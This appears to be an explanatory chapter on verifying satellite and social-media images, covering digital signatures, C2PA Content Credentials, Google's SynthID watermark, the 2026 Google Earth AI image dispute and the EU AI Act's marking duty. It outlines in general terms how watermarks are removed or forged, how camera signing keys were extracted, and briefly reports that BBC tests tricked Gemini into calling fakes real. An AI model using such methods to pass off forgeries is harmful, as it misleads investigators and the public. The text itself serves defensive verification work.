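Provenance checks can reveal any alteration to a file after its source signed it, and they can expose many synthetic images from generators that mark their output. They do not stop a forger who uses a generator that adds no mark. They also give an analyst almost no information about a picture without a signature or watermark, like many on social media.

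*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's watermark and distinguishes provenance from the detection of synthetic images. A detector estimates from an image's appearance whether a model generated it. A provenance check looks for information that somebody deliberately attached to the image or hid in it, so it can't work if nobody added any.

### Signing a file

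A digital signature lets a recipient check who released a file and whether it has changed since. The signer's software first computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file. Unlike a perceptual hash, which stays similar when images look similar, a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel value changes by one level.

The software then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key. In RSA, one common method, both steps are simple arithmetic. Suppose the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4:

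1. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the signature.
2. The analyst raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 4 again.
3. The analyst hashes the file they received. If the hash is 4, the signature is valid. If someone has altered the file and its hash is now 9, the check fails.

Real keys have hundreds of digits, so it is impractical to work out the private key from the public one. A certificate from a trusted organisation links the public key to the signer's name.

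A signature check detects even the smallest perturbation, and an attacker can't use gradients to defeat it. They have to steal the private key, alter the image before the signer signs it, or persuade the analyst to accept an unsigned file. But harmless changes, such as saving the image at a different quality, also invalidate the signature.

### From the satellite to the screenshot

Suppose a satellite photographs the compound on 10 March, and the picture ends up as a screenshot on social media. The file changes several times on the way:

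| Stage | What happens to the image | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The satellite records the scene | A covering or decoy is already in place |
| Ground station | The station receives compressed data | An intruder replaces data that the satellite did not sign |
| Processing | Software corrects colours and geometry | An insider alters the image before the operator signs it |
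| Sale | A reseller crops or converts the file | The new file no longer matches the operator's signature |
| Archive | The analyst stores the original | An intruder alters a file that nobody checks again |
| Screenshot | A user saves what is on the screen | The signature, coordinates and date are missing |

A signature protects a file only after it is signed. If the operator signs the finished product, the buyer can detect tampering during delivery but has to trust everything that happened earlier. Signing on board the satellite would extend the protection back to the sensor. The processing software would then have to check that signature, sign its own output and record how it had changed the image.

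The most useful precaution against the change detection attacks described earlier is to check both images' signatures immediately before the comparison. This would expose an altered archive image even if the intrusion happened months earlier. The check has to come before alignment, because alignment recalculates pixel values and invalidates the signature.

People have trusted satellite images largely because of who supplies them. In NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat calls them "kind of a safe bet" because companies or institutions usually control them and the source has been hard to imitate. That reasoning holds for a file from the operator's own server, but not for a screenshot with the operator's logo on it.

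The Open Geospatial Consortium, which sets international standards for map and satellite data, runs testbeds in which members build prototypes and connect them. Several have covered encrypting and signing geospatial data, and Testbed-20 in 2024 included work on integrity, provenance and trust. These trials can show that different organisations' systems work together, but they do not measure how well an operational system would withstand an intruder or a dishonest employee.

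### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the best-known standard for attaching signed histories to media files. The public name for these histories is Content Credentials. The software stores each one in a manifest, which contains:

- statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time of capture, or that a generative model produced it
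- a cryptographic hash that ties the manifest to this particular image
- a signature over the statements and the hash, with the signer's certificate

When someone edits the image in compatible software, the program writes a new manifest that lists the edits and includes the old one as a record of the source. If an operator signs an image of the compound and a newspaper crops and brightens it, a reader can see the operator's manifest, the two edits and the newspaper's signature. If a forger adds a crater with a program that does not support the standard, the manifest either disappears or no longer matches the image.

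The forger can also delete the manifest on purpose. Gowal and colleagues note that metadata often disappears by accident and is trivial to remove. In *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*, anlen and Gregory (2026), who work at the human rights organisation WITNESS, write that people screenshot, crop and repost images within minutes, which loses the provenance information. The C2PA standard allows a watermark or image fingerprint to link back to a stored copy of the manifest, but this works only if the watermark or fingerprint survives and someone has kept the manifest.

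Leica introduced the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023. Sony and Nikon have since offered them on some models, and Google's Pixel 10 phones sign the photographs they take. Google also adds Content Credentials to some generated pictures, starting with those from its Nano Banana Pro model, as Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini assistant can check Content Credentials and watermarks in files of up to 100 MB, but a complete satellite scene can easily be larger.

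Adoption of image signing by satellite operators is much less well documented. An analyst who depends on an operator's images should ask whether the operator signs them, at what stage, and whether resellers preserve the signature.

### Valid signatures on misleading pictures

A misleading picture can carry a valid signature. In 2025, shortly after Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera, a user showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine an unsigned picture with a new exposure and sign the result. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. The revocation was necessary, but it also cast doubt on genuine photographs from the same cameras.

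Older provenance systems failed because their secret keys could be extracted from the cameras. The security company ElcomSoft announced in 2010 and 2011 that it had done this with Canon and Nikon cameras and could make altered pictures pass the manufacturers' own checks. Those systems predate C2PA, and newer devices can keep keys in dedicated hardware. Still, a camera's owner can spend as long as they like attacking it, while an outsider has far less opportunity to attack a satellite or its operator's signing server.

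Someone can also photograph a synthetic image on a good screen, and the camera will attach a valid signature to the photograph. A depth measurement could reveal the flat screen, but it helps less with satellite images, which look flat anyway. A signature also cannot reveal a decoy or a printed pattern that was in the scene when the satellite passed.

Human rights groups have objected that a signed record of the place, time and device could identify a person who films soldiers or police. Supporters of the standard reply that it does not require the photographer's name and allows people to remove sensitive statements later. The Pixel 10 uses a separate key for each photograph, so nobody can link two photographs by comparing their keys.

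These replies address much of the technical risk if the software has safe defaults and people understand them. They don't fully answer the objection, because editors and courts may come to expect Content Credentials and distrust a witness who removed them for safety or owns an old phone. The best protection is to treat a missing credential as missing information rather than a sign of forgery.

### How SynthID works

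Metadata sits beside the image in the file, whereas a watermark is part of the image and can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID uses two neural networks, an encoder that alters the finished picture slightly and a decoder that looks for the alteration. Gowal and colleagues describe the training as a joint search for an encoder f and a decoder g. In slightly simplified form:

min over f and g of E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), "marked") + ℓ(g(τ(x)), "unmarked") ]

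Here x is an image and τ is a random change, such as compression, resizing or cropping. The loss ℓ is small when the decoder gives the right answer, and E is the average over many images and changes. The encoder must also keep the visible difference between x and f(x) below a set limit.

The watermark is therefore a kind of helpful perturbation. The encoder learns to make a neural network return a chosen answer without a person noticing the change. Averaging over random changes makes the mark durable, much as expectation over transformation does for a printed patch. To test invisibility, the developers compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, aiming to pick out the marked one 40 to 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

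The decoder compares its score with a threshold, so it can miss marked images and flag unmarked ones. Gowal and colleagues compared several watermarks after setting each threshold to flag 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake. SynthID-O, a version for Google's partners, missed the fewest marked images on average across many ordinary image changes, and its watermark was the least visible. Google developed SynthID-O and ran this test itself, and its own products use a different version.

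Gowal and colleagues found that a strong watermark is hard to hide in images with little structure, few colours or low contrast, and that leaving such images unmarked can improve the balance between the watermark's visibility and its durability. They do not discuss satellite images, but sand, snow and open water have these properties. A test on city scenes could therefore overestimate how well a watermark survives in an image of a remote desert compound.

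### What a watermark result is worth

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 images are synthetic. If 60 of those 100 carry a watermark, and the decoder still finds it in 90% of them after people have shared them but wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images, it will flag 54 marked images and about 10 unmarked ones.

About 84% of the flagged images are synthetic, compared with 16% for the detector in the earlier example, because the decoder raises so few false alarms. But the decoder misses 46 synthetic images. About 1 in 216 unflagged images is synthetic, compared with 1 in 100 before the check, so a negative result is only weak evidence that an image is authentic.

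| Result | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | The holder of this key signed exactly this file | A disguised scene, a photographed screen or a stolen key |
| Signature does not match | The file changed after signing | Harmless compression or cropping |
| No signature | Very little | A genuine picture whose metadata someone removed |
| Watermark found | A tool that adds this mark probably generated or edited part of the image | A trivial edit to a real photograph, or a forged mark |
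| No watermark found | The decoder found no mark that it recognises | A generator without a mark, or a mark that someone removed |

### The dispute over Google's assurance

The strongest public example in favour of watermarks is a false satellite picture from the Iran war in 2026. It appeared to show that US and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft painted on the ground while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. According to The Straits Times, the picture spread on Instagram, Threads and X, and the news agency AFP found a SynthID watermark in it. The watermark was direct evidence that a Google tool had produced or edited the picture, which could not be established from the picture's nonsensical coordinates.

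When Google Earth briefly offered generated images that July, Google told users that each one carried a SynthID watermark and that they could check a suspicious picture with Gemini or Google Lens. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists wrote that researchers had quickly disproved this. He cites only a post by Tal Hagin, the analyst who had drawn attention to the false aircraft picture, and does not describe the test, so it is unclear whether the watermark was missing, the decoder failed to find it, or Gemini reported the result wrongly.

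PetaPixel reports that SynthID itself worked on images from Google Earth in the BBC tests mentioned earlier, which tricked Gemini into calling fakes real. This suggests a weakness in the checking process more than in the watermark, though PetaPixel does not explain how the BBC tricked Gemini.

Two accounts disagree about which tool failed in a demonstration by Henk van Ess. The Insider's *Google убрала ИИ-генератор из Google Earth спустя сутки после запуска* reports that he showed Google's check could fail after a screen recording. Clubic's *Le nouvel outil d'IA de Google Earth est déjà détourné* reports that the tool was a detector from another company, Hive, which he tested with an altered video from Google Earth. If Clubic is right, the demonstration shows that Hive's detector can miss a watermarked fake, but not that the watermark was gone.

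A note that X users attached to Google's post claimed that SynthID marked only the generated parts of a Google Earth image, less than 25% of it in tested examples, according to The National's *Google Earth AI controversy* (2026). The National does not identify who ran those tests. Partial marking is not necessarily a defect, because the generated crater is the part an investigator wants to find. TechCabal's *What is SynthID, and how does it detect AI-generated images?* (2026) describes a Google detector that can highlight the marked regions. But a small region gives the detector less signal, especially after someone has shrunk the image.

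The chatbot can also misreport a correct result. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026), who works for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, reports that Gemini repeated its answer about the first file in a chat for every later file. Schenk used a real and a generated picture, and a real and a generated video. In all four chats, the second answer repeated the first, so Gemini cleared marked files and flagged real ones. Google reported on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this.

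On this evidence, Korda's "disproved" is too strong if it refers to the watermark. Google's assurance was also too strong, because an ordinary user gets an answer from Gemini, not directly from the decoder. Van Ess also objected that Google owns the generator, the watermark and the tools that read it. Better software would not remove that objection, and an outsider cannot easily check a disputed result.

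### Removing and forging marks

Gowal and colleagues state that perfect security is impossible and that the problem of training a watermark to withstand every deliberate attack is still largely unsolved. They focused on attackers with limited computing power and no access to the model's internals, and aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive.

Independent researchers have removed many published watermarks with methods similar to the purification described earlier. These methods can erase a watermark along with other faint signals, but they also remove some fine detail. Other researchers have forged watermarks by imitating the signal from marked images. An attacker could use a forged watermark to make a genuine photograph of a bombed school look synthetic. A simple AI edit to the photograph might have the same effect without forgery, because the watermark does not show whether the edit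 was a harmless correction or an invented crater.

Results for one watermark do not necessarily apply to another. A developer has published code that supposedly defeats SynthID, but Google denies that it works as claimed, and neither has produced a rigorous independent test. Clubic cites a Reuters test of Meta's Content Seal in which a check identified only 45% of 40 cropped pictures as AI-generated. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, but even 60% is poor for an edit as common as cropping.

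Wider access to the decoder makes the check more useful but also helps attackers. Anyone who can submit images and see the results can keep altering an image until the decoder no longer finds the mark. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* reports that Google withheld a public programming interface partly for this reason and planned to offer a controlled one to trusted partners. Limiting the number of queries also slows such attacks. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google released its SynthID detector for images and videos globally on 7 October 2026, with support for Apple's models to follow soon.

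The National reports that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs had also adopted the SynthID mark by May 2026. In July, however, Gemini could recognise only content from Google's tools, and Schenk notes that a picture from ChatGPT had to go through OpenAI's own checker. An investigator who tried only one checker could therefore miss a mark that another would have found. Many open-source generators add no mark at all.

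Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that since August 2026, Google has let users remove the visible label from AI-generated content while keeping the invisible one. The visible label was already easy to crop out, but when it is missing, casual viewers who would never think to run a check lose that warning.

### The EU's duty to mark synthetic images

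Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. According to Clubic, this requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and detection on 10 June.

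The duty has exceptions, including for tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the original. It applies to the provider of the generator, so it does little to stop a forger who downloads an open model and disables the marking.

The law could still make checks more useful against careless forgers. If 90 of the 100 synthetic images in the earlier example carried a watermark instead of 60, only about 1 in 520 unflagged images would be synthetic. This would not help against forgers who deliberately choose a generator that adds no watermark, and an analyst watching a hostile government's compound has to expect them.
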